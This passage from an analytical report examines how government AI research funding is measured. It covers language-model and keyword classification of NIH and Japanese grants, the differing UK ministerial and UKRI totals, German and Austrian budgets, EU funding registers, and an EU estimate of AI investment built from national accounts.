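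The study's handling of language is an example of countries A and B. For papers with English titles and abstracts, the team used SciBERT, the language model that the OECD later adapted for its work on societal goals. For the roughly 11% of articles in Chinese, the team searched for Chinese terms instead. The two methods are bound to have different values of *r* and *f*, and nearly all the Chinese-language articles come from one country.

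### Screening NIH grants with a language model

Later researchers could more simply ask a general-purpose language model to read each abstract. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, did this for 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal year 2025. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each project's title, abstract and index terms. They told it to count a project only if developing or applying AI was a substantive part of it, and to leave out ordinary statistics and computing. They considered keywords too crude because biomedical abstracts often mix the language of statistics, bioinformatics and AI.

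The model classified 9,363 projects, or 15.9%, as AI. These projects received $675,129 on average, compared with $595,135 for the others. Multiplying each average by the number of projects gives about $6.3 billion for AI out of $35.7 billion, or 17.7% of the money.

NIH's own plans for the same year contain much smaller figures. NITRD separates core AI from "AI crosscut", which is AI work reported under programmes with a different main focus.

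| What is counted at NIH, fiscal year 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core AI, as planned | $309 million |
| Core AI and AI crosscut, as planned | $1.12 billion |
| Full awards of all projects the language model classified as AI | About $6.3 billion |

For one agency in one year, the highest figure is about twenty times the lowest. Differences between planned and actual spending can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from differences in definition. The language-model total includes the full amount of every award, while an official preparing a budget table might include only the cost of the AI work, or nothing. Comparing the core figure for the United States with a total of full awards for another country would be worthless.

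It is also unclear how accurate the 15.9% is. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't report *r* or *f*, and quite different true shares would fit their result:

| AI projects found (*r*) | Other projects wrongly counted (*f*) | True share implied by 15.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 8% | 9.6% |
| 70% | 2% | 20.4% |

Some signs suggest that *f* may not be tiny. The paper's list of common phrases from its descriptions of the AI projects includes "bioinformatics for gene expression analysis", "single cell" and "cells". Such projects may well use machine learning, but the phrases could equally describe ordinary computing that the model was told to leave out.

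In a second step, the model sorted the AI projects by disease and at first put 41.5% of them under "other". Human review and new rules reduced that to 17.7%. But this step covered only projects that the model had classified as AI, so it could not recover any that had been wrongly excluded.

Some of the money may not be for R&D. The model classified 14.7% of the AI projects as clinical deployment or implementation. Some of these may be research into how hospitals adopt new tools, but others may be closer to putting existing technology into use, which the Frascati rules exclude from R&D.

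### Comparing projects across languages

English-language records from one agency are fairly easy to classify. But five of the 13 streams in the OECD's 2021 study belong to Japanese, French, Spanish or Dutch funders. A list of English terms doesn't work on an abstract written in Japanese, so someone has to translate either the terms or the abstracts.

Kimura-Ida (2026), in *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT*, tested how much this matters. The study, from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, used 264,881 projects from KAKENHI, the main Japanese grant programme for academic research, and about 328,000 from NIH, NSF and UK Research and Innovation. The projects date from about 2017 to 2025 and cover all subjects, not only AI.

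Kimura-Ida used a model that turns a whole title and abstract into a list of 384 numbers. The model resembles the word embeddings in the OECD's method, but its developers trained it to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings in different languages. If it did this perfectly, a Japanese abstract and its English translation would get the same numbers.

The test used 1,000 randomly chosen Japanese projects. A language model translated each one into English, and Kimura-Ida measured the distance between the embeddings of the two versions. The distance averaged 0.62, compared with about 0.75 between either version and the most similar American and British projects. All the embeddings have length 1, so a distance *d* corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − *d*²/2, which gives similarities of about 0.81 and 0.72.

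On average, the model therefore placed a translation closer to its original than it placed somebody else's project, but not much closer. A classifier that applies a cut-off to these numbers could count a project near the cut-off as AI in Japanese but not in English.

Kimura-Ida also looked up the ten American and British projects nearest to each version. On average, 2.9 of the ten were the same, whereas two random sets of ten from about 328,000 projects would almost never share even one. The differences may also have little effect on classification. If the Japanese version of a robotics project has ten robotics projects around it and the English version has ten different ones, a classifier would probably reach the same answer both times. Kimura-Ida did not check how often the subject changed along with the neighbours, so the study can't provide values of *r* or *f* for Japanese grants.

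English summaries written by the researchers did no better. In a separate sample of 1,000 projects with summaries written by their authors in both languages, the two versions were on average 0.71 apart and shared only 2.2 of their ten neighbours. One likely reason is that authors don't translate their summaries word for word. They may shorten them or stress different things for foreign readers. An agency that already has English abstracts may therefore get more consistent results by translating the originals.

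Kimura-Ida recommends the method for broad comparisons, such as how widely a funder spreads its money across subjects, but advises caution about exact matches between projects. Deciding whether a particular grant counts as AI research is closer to exact matching.

### What better models can fix

Language models have improved much since GPT-4o-mini. A strong current model should have little trouble telling a zebrafish's neural network from an artificial one, or recognising AI research in an abstract that uses none of the standard terms. It should also translate well. These improvements raise *r*, lower *f* and, perhaps most usefully for comparisons, make both more similar across countries.

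Some problems remain however good the model is:

- If a university pays for the research from its block grant, or a defence agency keeps its records secret, there is no text to classify.
- If the abstract is two sentences long and mentions only the disease, even an expert could not tell that the project uses AI.
- An abstract rarely says how much of the budget goes to the AI part of a project. A model can guess, but nothing in the text will show whether the guess is right.
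- People have to decide whether a clinical trial with an AI component counts as AI research. A model can apply either answer consistently, but it can't settle which one a government should use.

Applicants also choose their words with the funder in mind. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite research linking promotional language in grant applications to success in winning funding. If AI is in fashion, applicants have a reason to give it a larger role in the abstract than it will have in the research, and a model that reads only the abstract is unlikely to detect the difference.

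### Why trends within one funder are more reliable

Searching grant descriptions is best suited to tracking one funder over time. The same rule applies to every project in every year, and anyone with the records can repeat the search. Errors that stay constant distort a trend much less than they distort a comparison between countries.

Suppose that country A raises AI's true share from 10% to 15%, with *r* still at 80% and *f* at 2%. The measured share rises from 9.8% to 13.7%, which is growth of 40% instead of 50%. The method understates the change, but it gets the direction and approximate size right. This works without knowing *r* or *f*, as long as neither changes.

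The classifier's error rates may change over time. If applicants began to use standard AI terms and *r* rose from 60% to 80% as a result, while the true share stayed at 10%, the measured share would rise from 7.8% to 9.8% with no new money for AI.

A funder can also make its own figures hard to compare over time by changing its method. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) describes a system that has sorted the agency's spending into categories since 2008. The agency changed its reporting method from fiscal year 2025, partly to reduce double counting, and warned that some of the decreases in the new figures reflect the method and not the funding (NIH, 2026). For categories that changed by 2% or more, it also gives figures for 2023 and 2024 in parentheses. Anyone who replaces a term list with a language model should do something similar and apply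 both to the same few years of grants, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the model. Keeping a copy of the model would also help, since a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

The OECD's finding that AI funding across nine funding streams rose fourfold between 2008 and 2018 holds up fairly well against these objections. Changing vocabulary could explain the whole rise through *r* only if the search found no more than a quarter of AI money in 2008 and nearly all of it in 2018. Passing mentions of AI are a more plausible source of exaggeration. If *f* rose from 1% to 3% as machine learning became a routine tool, that alone would add almost two percentage points to the measured share, a large increase for a funder that had been spending 3% or 4% of its money on AI.

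## The United Kingdom: several AI totals and no official series

The United Kingdom's main statistical releases give no figure for AI, and the totals that ministers have announced since 2023 cover different payers, periods and activities. Yet the country ought to be one of the easier ones to measure. Its largest public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), combines seven research councils, the business innovation agency Innovate UK, and Research England, which pays English universities their block grants. UKRI also publishes records of its projects online.

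### What the official statistics break down

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes two annual sets of figures that cover government money for R&D. One follows the government's own spending. According to ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026), this came to £20.4 billion in the financial year 2024–25:

| Who spent the money | Net R&D spending |
|---|---|
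| UKRI, apart from Research England | £6.8 billion |
| Civil departments | £5.8 billion |
| Higher education funding bodies, including Research England | £3.4 billion |
| Ministry of Defence | £3.1 billion |
| Contributions to the EU's Horizon Europe and Copernicus programmes | £1.2 billion |

The other set is the British version of GERD. In ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026), the total for 2024 is £79.4 billion. Businesses carried out 70% of this, universities 23%, government bodies 6%, and charities and other non-profit organisations 1%. The university figure is an estimate because the cost data were not ready in time. Neither bulletin mentions AI.

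The way ONS collects the government figures makes an AI category hard to add. ONS sends a spreadsheet questionnaire to government departments and funding bodies. About 58 replies cover some 140 organisations, with UKRI answering for all seven research councils (ONS, 2020). ONS therefore receives spending totals but no grant descriptions.

Until 2018, a reader could look up spending by each research council and use the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of the country's computer science, as a rough guide to AI spending. ONS stopped publishing those figures when the councils became part of UKRI. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that UKRI will also no longer confirm an overall budget settlement for each council.

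The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) also organises its figures by institution. Its R&D plans for the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30, published in October 2025, allocate £38.6 billion to UKRI, £8.7 billion to EU programmes and smaller sums to bodies such as the space agency and the Met Office. The only line with AI in its name is for the AI Security Institute, which does safety research and is funded separately from UKRI. DSIT left about £3 billion of its £58.5 billion out of this breakdown because it was still settling the details of some programmes.

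The department no longer exists. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that the government would divide DSIT's work among other departments. Science went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. ONS advises caution with departmental trends after such reorganisations, and anyone who adds up AI budgets by department will now have to trace DSIT's former spending to the departments that took over its work.

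### The totals ministers have given

In the absence of a regular series, most British figures for AI come from answers to parliamentary questions and from press releases.

| Date | Total | Who pays | Period | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Over £2.5 billion | "The government" | Since 2014 | Not stated |
| October 2024 | Over £1 billion | UKRI | Not stated | Research, doctoral training, responsible AI, help for businesses adopting AI |
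| January 2025 | £1 billion | Public funders | Not stated | Much the same list, plus research hubs |
| November 2025 | £2 billion | The government | 2026 to 2030 | The AI Opportunities Action Plan, including AI for science |
| February 2026 | £1.6 billion | UKRI, partly on DSIT's behalf | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Programmes aimed at AI, including support for companies |

The £2.5 billion figure for AI came from a reply to a question about future spending. PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government IT, reported that the former minister Matt Hancock had asked what all departments planned to spend on five critical technologies in the coming financial year. For AI, the science minister, Andrew Griffith, gave only what the government had spent since 2014. For the other four he gave future commitments, such as £2.5 billion over ten years for quantum technologies. Griffith added that "most"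 of the published commitments covered all departments, but he didn't say whether the AI figure did. He also didn't separate research from computers, training or the purchase of AI systems for public services.

The October 2024 answer gives more detail about what the total covers. The minister Feryal Clark said that UKRI had allocated over £1 billion to AI research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the parliamentary record. Clark's examples included doctoral training, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and Bridge AI, which helps businesses adopt the technology, so "AI research" here includes skills and some adoption. Clark gave no start or end date for the funding and did not mention computing.

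Three months later the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the country's publicly funded portfolio of AI R&D was worth £1 billion. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces his answer, which gave five examples, four of them also in Clark's answer. The two ministers were probably describing the same awards, although Clark attributed them to UKRI and Vallance to public funding in general. If so, the £1 billion excludes AI research that the defence ministry and other departments fund themselves.

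"Portfolio" normally means the full value of all awards running at a given time, which can be much larger than a year's spending. For example, a funder that starts £250 million of four-year projects every year has a portfolio of £1 billion but spends £250 million a year.

The £2 billion comes from the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* and covers investment from 2026 to 2030 to deliver the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's general programme for AI. Up to £137 million of it is for using AI in science. UKRI will help deliver that £137 million, so adding the £2 billion to UKRI's £1.6 billion risks counting some money twice.

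The newest package covers much more than research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), from October, includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and some of that money is presumably for R&D. It also includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, which is not R&D because it puts existing tools to use. Another £60 million is for a state fund that invests in AI companies, but the fund's share purchases do not count towards GBARD. The laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but these are not public money.

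The £2.5 billion works out at roughly £250 million a year and the £1.6 billion at almost £400 million, an apparent rise of nearly 60%. The true rise could be much larger or much smaller, because the earlier total may include departments and activities that the later one leaves out, and the later one may count kinds of support that Griffith did not.

### What is in the £1.6 billion

The £1.6 billion is the best documented total because UKRI has published the budget behind it. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* described it in February 2026 as money "directly targeted at the AI sector" over four years. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published two months earlier, gives the exact sum as £1,584 million.

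UKRI now divides its budget into four "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government priorities, support for innovative companies, and the foundations of the research system, such as institutes and doctoral training. The AI money comes from two of them, with about £1,133 million for government priorities and £452 million for companies. More than a quarter of the total goes to business support, mostly through Innovate UK. Some of that will pay for research inside companies, but UKRI also plans to use money in this area to help young AI firms get products ready for sale, and not all of that work would count as R&D.

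Times Higher Education reported that British spending on AI research would reach almost £400 million a year by 2030. That figure covers only the government-priorities part, which rises from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30. This increase of £254 million is slightly more than the growth of the whole bucket, from £1,924 million to £2,176 million, so the rest of the bucket as a whole gets no increase even before inflation.

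The £1.6 billion budget includes work that UKRI will do on DSIT's behalf, and the government warned that this part could change as it finalised its plans. DSIT also described its R&D allocations as a guide that would not necessarily match what organisations went on to spend. Only later accounts can show how much of the budget UKRI used for AI.

The government had already announced some of the projects under the AI strategy, too. UKRI lists three: up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer in Cambridge. These total up to £423 million, but UKRI does not say how much of that is included in the £1.6 billion. Anyone adding up figures from press releases could easily count the same money in both 2025 and 2026.

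Both UKRI and the government called the £1.6 billion a record. The published budget does not allow anyone to check this, though it may well be true. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) found that the new allocations cannot be compared with those of previous years. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* helps explain why. Where several councils have a strong interest in a subject such as AI, UKRI will now run one programme for the whole organisation. Some grants that a council would once have paid from its own budget may therefore move into the AI line, which would then grow without any extra AI research.

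UKRI also calls AI its biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030. This can only be a comparison with other subjects and industries, because the same budget gives £1,630 million to research institutes and £3,467 million to training and other support for researchers.

The rest of the budget also funds a good deal of AI work. The AI line excludes large-scale computing (£750 million), doctoral training, university block grants, grants for ideas that researchers propose themselves, and AI work in other industrial programmes. UKRI's delivery plan for 2026–27 lists £52 million under advanced manufacturing for centres that promote the use of robots, and three programmes under professional and financial services on AI in new business models. In its AI strategy, UKRI acknowledges that the £1.6 billion is only part of its investment in AI. The strategy doesn't give an amount for any of its six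 priority areas, which include skills, computing and adoption as well as research.

### Why the AI share can be 4% or 10 to 15%

The £1,584 million is 4.1% of UKRI's £38,586 million for the four years. The OECD's text search put AI at between 10% and 15% of 2019 spending at both the research councils and Innovate UK. At first sight, AI's share appears to have fallen by more than half while AI was attracting more attention than ever.

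That may not have happened, because the two percentages measure different things. UKRI's figure is the share of money its managers have set aside for AI, while the OECD's is the share that went to projects involving AI, whichever budget paid for them.

| Spending | In UKRI's £1.6 billion? | Found by a text search? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from an AI programme to develop a new learning algorithm | Yes | Yes |
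| Grant from an open call to study proteins using machine learning | No | Yes, probably in full |
| Robotics centre in the advanced manufacturing programme | No | Only if its description contains AI terms |
| Computer science professor paid from a university block grant | No | No |

The percentages also have different denominators. UKRI's £38.6 billion total includes £8.9 billion of research block grants from Research England, which the OECD's search did not cover. Excluding these grants reduces the total to about £29.7 billion and raises the AI line's share to 5.3%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

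Most of the remaining difference could come from AI projects outside the AI line. Suppose a text search would find AI in every project that the line pays for, and in a fraction *x* of the other £28.1 billion. The share it measured, in billions of pounds, would be

m = (1.584 + 28.1 × x) / 29.7

For *m* to be 10%, *x* has to be about 5%, and for *m* to be 15%, *x* has to be about 10%. The two figures therefore agree if between about 5% and 10% of UKRI's other spending goes to projects that mention AI. That is quite plausible, since NIH had a far wider gap between its core AI budget and the full value of its AI projects.

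The real numbers could differ from this example. The OECD's share may be somewhat too high, because the search probably counts whole awards and mislabels some projects. But the 10 to 15% figure dates from 2019, and researchers in most fields now use AI more, so the same search on this year's grants would very likely give a higher share.

An international comparison should use the same kind of figure for each country. Comparing Britain's 4% with a share found by searching another country's grants would make Britain appear to lag purely because of the method. The £1.6 billion is better compared with other governments' dedicated AI programmes, provided that the comparison treats the company support and the work for DSIT the same way on both sides.

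### What an outsider can find in the grant records

Anyone can build an unofficial series from Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database, which is also the source of the OECD's British data. A typical record gives the project's title and summary, the people and institution responsible, the funder, the start and end dates and the amount of the award. One can search the summaries for AI terms, or use a language model to identify AI projects from them, and then add up the awards.

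Anyone doing this still has to choose whether to add up new awards, spending or the live portfolio. For a £1.2 million project that starts in October 2026 and runs for four years, a total of new awards puts the whole £1.2 million in the financial year 2026–27. An estimate of spending puts £150,000 in that year if the money is spent evenly, because only six months of the project fall before April. A total for the live portfolio includes the full £1.2 million in each of the five financial years that the project touches. All three methods are legitimate, but only the estimate of spending resembles what ONS reports.

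An outsider could use the records to extend the OECD's search to the years after 2019 and see whether AI's share of British grants has grown. They could also see which universities receive the money, and whether any growth is in computer science or in fields that use AI as a tool. Grant searches work best for comparisons like these, within a single funder.

The database is less useful for checking the £1.6 billion. A project summary shows that a grant involves AI, but not whether UKRI paid for it from the AI line, the life sciences line or the money for open calls. The database also omits block-funded work and the defence ministry's own research.

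UKRI is working on two changes that could make AI spending easier to track. It has begun to use automatic text analysis to assign subjects to funding applications, so that reports from its data warehouse are consistent. It also plans to connect its records of applications, payments and results, so that staff can follow money from application to result. If UKRI included AI among the subjects and published the labels together with the payments, Britain would have something close to an official series. So far UKRI has presented both changes as tools for managing its own work.

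### How UKRI plans to measure progress

In March 2026, a member of parliament asked how the government would judge the AI strategy, which runs to 2031. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that UKRI would publish and update a delivery plan, and that there would be a quarterly scorecard and an annual review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament would hear about progress through UKRI's annual report and answers to further questions. Narayan said the measures would include UKRI's contribution to economic growth, but did not mention an annual figure for AI spending.

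When UKRI launched the strategy in February, it said the delivery plan would follow "shortly". Its general plan for 2026–27 has a short section on AI with two numerical targets. At least 90% of the postgraduate students UKRI funds should have access to relevant AI training, and UKRI should open at least four new supercomputing services.

The targets for which ministers hold UKRI to account do not include an AI spending figure either. In UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026), the aim for 2031 is only to have implemented the AI strategy. By December 2026, UKRI should have approved plans for its priority programmes, one of which covers AI. It expects to invest around £2.7 billion across these programmes this year, and over at least five years it wants every £1 of public money in this kind of work to attract £3 from elsewhere.

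UKRI could meet all of these targets whether it spent more or less than £1.6 billion on AI. Students can have access to training that costs very little, and a supercomputer counts towards the target even if climate scientists are its main users. To find out what happened to the money, Parliament would need UKRI to report its actual spending on the AI line each year, divided between research, skills, computing and business support, and to estimate how much AI work its other budgets paid for.

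## Other European countries: strategy budgets, programme records and estimates

EU governments report their research budgets (GBARD) to Eurostat by purpose, but AI is not one of the listed purposes. Figures for these countries therefore come from national budgets, EU programme records or estimates based on broader statistics.

### Germany: €125 million or €800 million

The German federal budget doesn't state how much goes to AI. Agora Digitale Transformation, a think tank, has tried to work it out. Menhard (2026), in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, reports its results for the 2026 core budget, which leaves out the government's special funds:

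| What counts as AI spending | Total |
|---|---|
| Every budget line with a clear connection to AI, in full | Just over €800 million |
| Only the relevant items in the notes that explain those lines | Just under €400 million |
| Only items that are clearly for AI and nothing else | About €125 million |

The last two rows differ by €274 million, the total for items that fund both AI and other things. The budget doesn't give AI's share of these items.

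The €800 million is based on budget lines with a visible connection to AI. It isn't a maximum, because it probably misses AI work that research institutes pay for from their block grants or that researchers propose in open competitions. It may also include money that isn't for research. The research ministry accounts for 72% of the €800 million, or about €580 million, and the digital ministry for 14%.

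A government task force came close to producing a better figure in 2026, when it listed some 440 AI measures across the ministries and noted where they overlapped, but it gave no amounts. Stephanie Gast Zepeda, who leads Agora's work on the digital budget, has asked the government to publish the list with amounts and to show AI spending across all ministries in the budget.

In the draft budget for 2027, the digital ministry's largest AI line falls by about 9%, while a line for distributed computing and AI, which the economy ministry manages in a special fund, rises from €10 million to €250 million. AI spending could therefore appear to fall if only the core budget is counted, but rise sharply if special funds are included. Much of that increase would be for infrastructure, so neither count would show how spending on AI research had changed.

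Germany's federal auditors, the Bundesrechnungshof, have described similar problems at the research ministry. Their *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025) reports that the ministry's draft budget for 2026 was €21.3 billion. The ministry also managed almost €2 billion in other parts of the federal budget, equal to 9.3% of its own budget, up from 3.3% a year earlier. The auditors complained that the ministry had split funding for one programme to strengthen research institutions between its own budget and these other parts, which made the budget less transparent.

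AI money is in both places too. The special fund for infrastructure has a line for research under the government's high-tech programme. The draft cut this line from €398 million to €330 million. The auditors list AI among the areas affected, with €97 million beside it. This is probably what AI would still receive rather than the amount cut, because it is more than the whole €68 million reduction.

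In the core budget, the ministry listed its AI lines under IT protection, where few people looking for AI research would think to check. Germany's constitution allows extra borrowing for defence and some other security spending, including the protection of IT systems, once the total exceeds 1% of GDP. The ministry assigned seven lines worth €963 million to IT protection, including one for software and AI and another for AI computing infrastructure. It had previously described the same group of lines as innovation through new and critical technologies, intended to keep German industry competitive. The Bundesrechnungshof questioned whether the spending met the conditions for extra borrowing and asked the government to define IT protection more precisely. The ministry rejected most of the report's criticisms.

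The auditors made a related complaint in 2026. Menhard (2026) reports in *Digitalminister macht IT-Sicherheit per Vogelstimmen-App* that they found the government had put money into robotics research and a birdsong app instead of IT security measures. Robotics research can easily be AI-related in the OECD's sense, so a search of budget headings may miss AI research that a ministry has filed under security.

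### Austria: a strategy without a budget

Austria's audit office, the Rechnungshof Österreich, examined AI in the federal administration in 2024 and found that the government's 2021 AI strategy contained 64 measures but had no link to the planned budget. Its report, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), compares the strategy with those of selected other EU countries, which did give budgets or a financial framework for AI. The European Commission had asked for this in 2018, and the Council, where national governments meet, had supported the request.

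The strategy didn't clearly assign its measures to ministries either, so it was unclear which ministries' accounts would show the spending. Responsibility for digital policy had also moved several times since 2018, most recently from the finance ministry to the chancellery in May 2024. The climate ministry organised the funding of AI research.

The auditors themselves counted 35 AI applications and projects in four ministries as of June 2024. The list is useful for seeing where the administration uses AI, but most such systems are not research. The Rechnungshof Österreich also warned that the EU's legal definition of an AI system contains vague terms that different bodies may apply differently. A future Austrian AI budget could have the same problem.

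### EU programmes: many registers and no common label

Money from the EU's own budget is a separate problem because it goes to researchers in every member state. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, examines whether outsiders can trace the EU's AI funding through public records. It covers the programmes in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, as well as the European Investment Bank and its investment fund, but not what member states spend from their own budgets. Warso and Keseru checked how each public register labels AI, how complete and current it is, and whether users can download the data in bulk.

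The result is a map of the sources rather than a total. No label for AI works across the registers:

| Register | What it lists | How a user can find AI |
|---|---|---|
| CORDIS | EU research projects | Subject tags that include AI topics |
| Financial Transparency System | Recipients of EU money | A budget line named "Artificial Intelligence", in one programme only |
| EIC Data Hub | Companies backed by the European Innovation Council | A combined category for AI, data and IT |
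| Funding and Tenders Portal | Calls for proposals and funded projects | Keyword search |
| Kohesio | Regional development projects | Broader IT codes, none for AI |
| European Investment Bank project list | Loans and other financing | Keyword search |

CORDIS is the best of these for research. A machine-learning system assigns its subject tags from project titles, abstracts and results, and staff review them. The tags can still be wrong, but the same system covers the whole register.

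The only EU budget line named after AI belongs to the Digital Europe programme, which pays for things such as testing facilities and hubs that help businesses adopt digital technology. Much of this is not R&D. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has no line for AI because it funds AI work across many subject areas. A total taken from the AI budget line would therefore miss most of the EU's AI research and include much other spending.

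EU spending is hardest to trace when it goes through intermediaries. The European Investment Fund puts money into venture capital funds, which then invest in companies. For one EU scheme, it names the supported companies, in PDF files only, but doesn't publish the amounts or which fund invested in which company. These limits matter a great deal for studying the AI industry but less for comparing research budgets, because GBARD excludes share purchases.

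The EU's pandemic recovery fund is a bigger obstacle. It pays national governments for reaching agreed milestones, not for particular projects, and each country has to list only its 100 largest final recipients. Governments can also use this money, or EU regional funds, to pay their national share of the AI Factories, a group of supercomputing sites for AI. Adding an EU total to national totals could therefore count the same money twice.

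Announcements also repeat earlier ones. In 2018 the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. In 2025 it presented the same amount, from the same programmes, as a new milestone.

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission label AI support consistently across all EU spending, both when planning it and when paying it out. The Commission refused, citing cost and administrative burden, and the Council backed the refusal. Warso and Keseru conclude that headline figures for EU AI funding are effectively unverifiable. This is fair for totals that mix grants, guarantees and private pledges, but it goes too far for research grants alone, because anyone can download and search the CORDIS records, as the OECD did in 2021.

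### Estimating AI investment from national accounts

In September 2025, Fonteneau and colleagues published an estimate that doesn't depend on finding AI in budgets or grant records. They worked with the European Commission and began with official totals for spending on things that AI requires, such as research, software and skilled staff. They then multiplied each total by its estimated AI share, the AI intensity coefficient:

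AI investment = Σᵢ Xᵢ × cᵢ

Here *Xᵢ* is a country's total spending on item *i* and *cᵢ* is the coefficient for that item. There are ten items in four groups:

| Group | Item | What the coefficient measures |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | IT specialists' pay | AI specialists as a share of IT specialists |
| Skills | University teachers' pay | AI programmes as a share of university programmes |
| Skills | Corporate training | AI patents as a share of all patents |
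| Research | R&D | The average of AI's share of patents and AI's share of scientific publications |
| Data and equipment | Hardware, software and databases, telecoms equipment | AI patents relative to patents in information and communication technology (ICT) |
| Other intellectual property | Organisational capital, brand, design | AI patents as a share of all patents |

Organisational capital means a company's knowledge of how to run itself, including the management work needed to reorganise around a new technology.

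Suppose that AI accounts for 2% of a country's patents and 14% of its publications. The coefficient for R&D is then (2% + 14%) / 2, or 8%. With one item from each group, the sum might look like this:

| Item | Total spending | Coefficient | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT specialists' pay | €3 billion | 15% | €450 million |
| R&D | €10 billion | 8% | €800 million |
| Software and databases | €4 billion | 20% | €800 million |
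| Organisational capital | €5 billion | 2% | €100 million |
| Total | | | €2,150 million |

If universities and other public bodies account for €2 billion of the R&D, the public research part is €160 million, or about 7% of the total. Only this part is relevant to government research spending.

The total for the 27 EU countries in 2023 was €257 billion, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Skills made up 41%, data and equipment 37%, R&D 13% and other intellectual property 9%. The private sector accounted for 73% of the total. Pay for AI specialists alone came to €101 billion, three times the €33.4 billion for R&D.

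These figures use a very broad definition of investment, which changes whether the EU appears to have met its AI investment target. In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment. The Commission's research centre estimated €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020, below the target. *What gets measured gets managed*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes the target as largely met in 2023 based on the €257 billion figure, which is almost thirteen times the target.

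Actual growth can explain only a little of that difference. The research centre's estimate had grown by at most 28% in its latest year, and three more years at that rate would have raised even the upper figure to only about €34 billion. Most of the rest must come from the change of method, so comparing €257 billion with a target set under an older, narrower measure means little. The same goes for the €200 billion that the EU said in 2025 it would mobilise for AI, three-quarters of it from private pledges.

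### Why France appears to invest three times as much as Germany in AI software

The estimate puts total AI investment at €59.2 billion in Germany and €44.1 billion in France, but investment in software and databases at only €6.1 billion in Germany and €18.9 billion in France. Fonteneau and colleagues suggest that France's figure for software and databases is high because its AI start-ups are thriving.

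The coefficients don't support this explanation, because they attribute nearly the same share of software investment to AI in France (20.7%) and Germany (20.5%). The gap comes from the totals to which they are applied. Dividing each estimate by its coefficient gives about €91 billion of software investment in France and €30 billion in Germany. French organisations may really invest three times as much in software overall. Statisticians in the two countries may also put different values on software that organisations write for their own use, which is hard to value because nobody sells it. Either way, the figure doesn't show that France is ahead in AI.

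The Irish research figure has a similar problem. Ireland's €4.3 billion of AI R&D is more than France's €3.9 billion, which implies that the two countries invest about the same amount in research overall, roughly €52 billion each, although Ireland has only about five million people. This is probably because national accounts treat the purchase of existing research results as investment, and multinational companies hold a great deal of intellectual property in Ireland. A company can therefore raise Ireland's recorded research investment by moving patents there, without hiring any scientists.

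### How much of the estimate is public research

Public R&D makes up 2.1% of the EU total, or about €5.4 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues give comparable research figures for four other countries, which makes it possible to work out the public amounts:

| | AI R&D, 2023 | Public share | Public AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €89.8 billion | 26% | €23.4 billion |
| EU countries | €33.4 billion | 16.2% | €5.4 billion |
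| United Kingdom | €5.0 billion | 43% | €2.1 billion |
| Canada | €2.6 billion | 46% | €1.2 billion |
| Japan | €10.5 billion | 11% | €1.2 billion |

This looks like the international comparison of government AI research that official statistics lack. Unfortunately, "public" here doesn't mean that the government paid.

The estimate treats three industries as public: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. It treats all others as private. National accounts normally record research investment under the organisation that owns the results, so a ministry's grant to a company for AI research counts as private if the company keeps the results. A private hospital's research counts as public because it falls under health.

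Research institutes are probably the largest problem. The industry classification puts scientific research in a separate division, which is not among the three public industries. The Max Planck Society and similar German institutes would normally belong there and so count as private, although the state pays most of their costs. The German research ministry's draft budget for 2026 allocated €8.1 billion to research institutions and €5.3 billion to project funding.

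A rough check suggests that the definition misses a lot of public money. The average EU coefficient for R&D works out at about 8%, so €5.4 billion of public AI research implies about €66 billion of total public research. EU governments budgeted €127.1 billion for R&D in 2024. The two totals measure different things and are a year apart, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the estimate counts much government-funded research as private.

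Another reason not to use the table to compare governments is that, for R&D, the method applies one coefficient per country to both public and private research. It therefore assumes that AI makes up the same share of a government's research as of companies' research. The 16.2% is the public share of all EU research investment, and the method would give the same figure for biotechnology or any other subject.

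In the invented country above, suppose grant records showed that AI accounted for 12% of public research money and 7% of companies'. Public AI research would be €240 million and private AI research €560 million. The sum is still €800 million, so the method would get the national total right, but it would put public AI research at €160 million, a third too low. If the government doubled AI's share of its grants, the estimate would not change until researchers produced more AI papers or patents.

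### Whether patents and papers can stand in for grants

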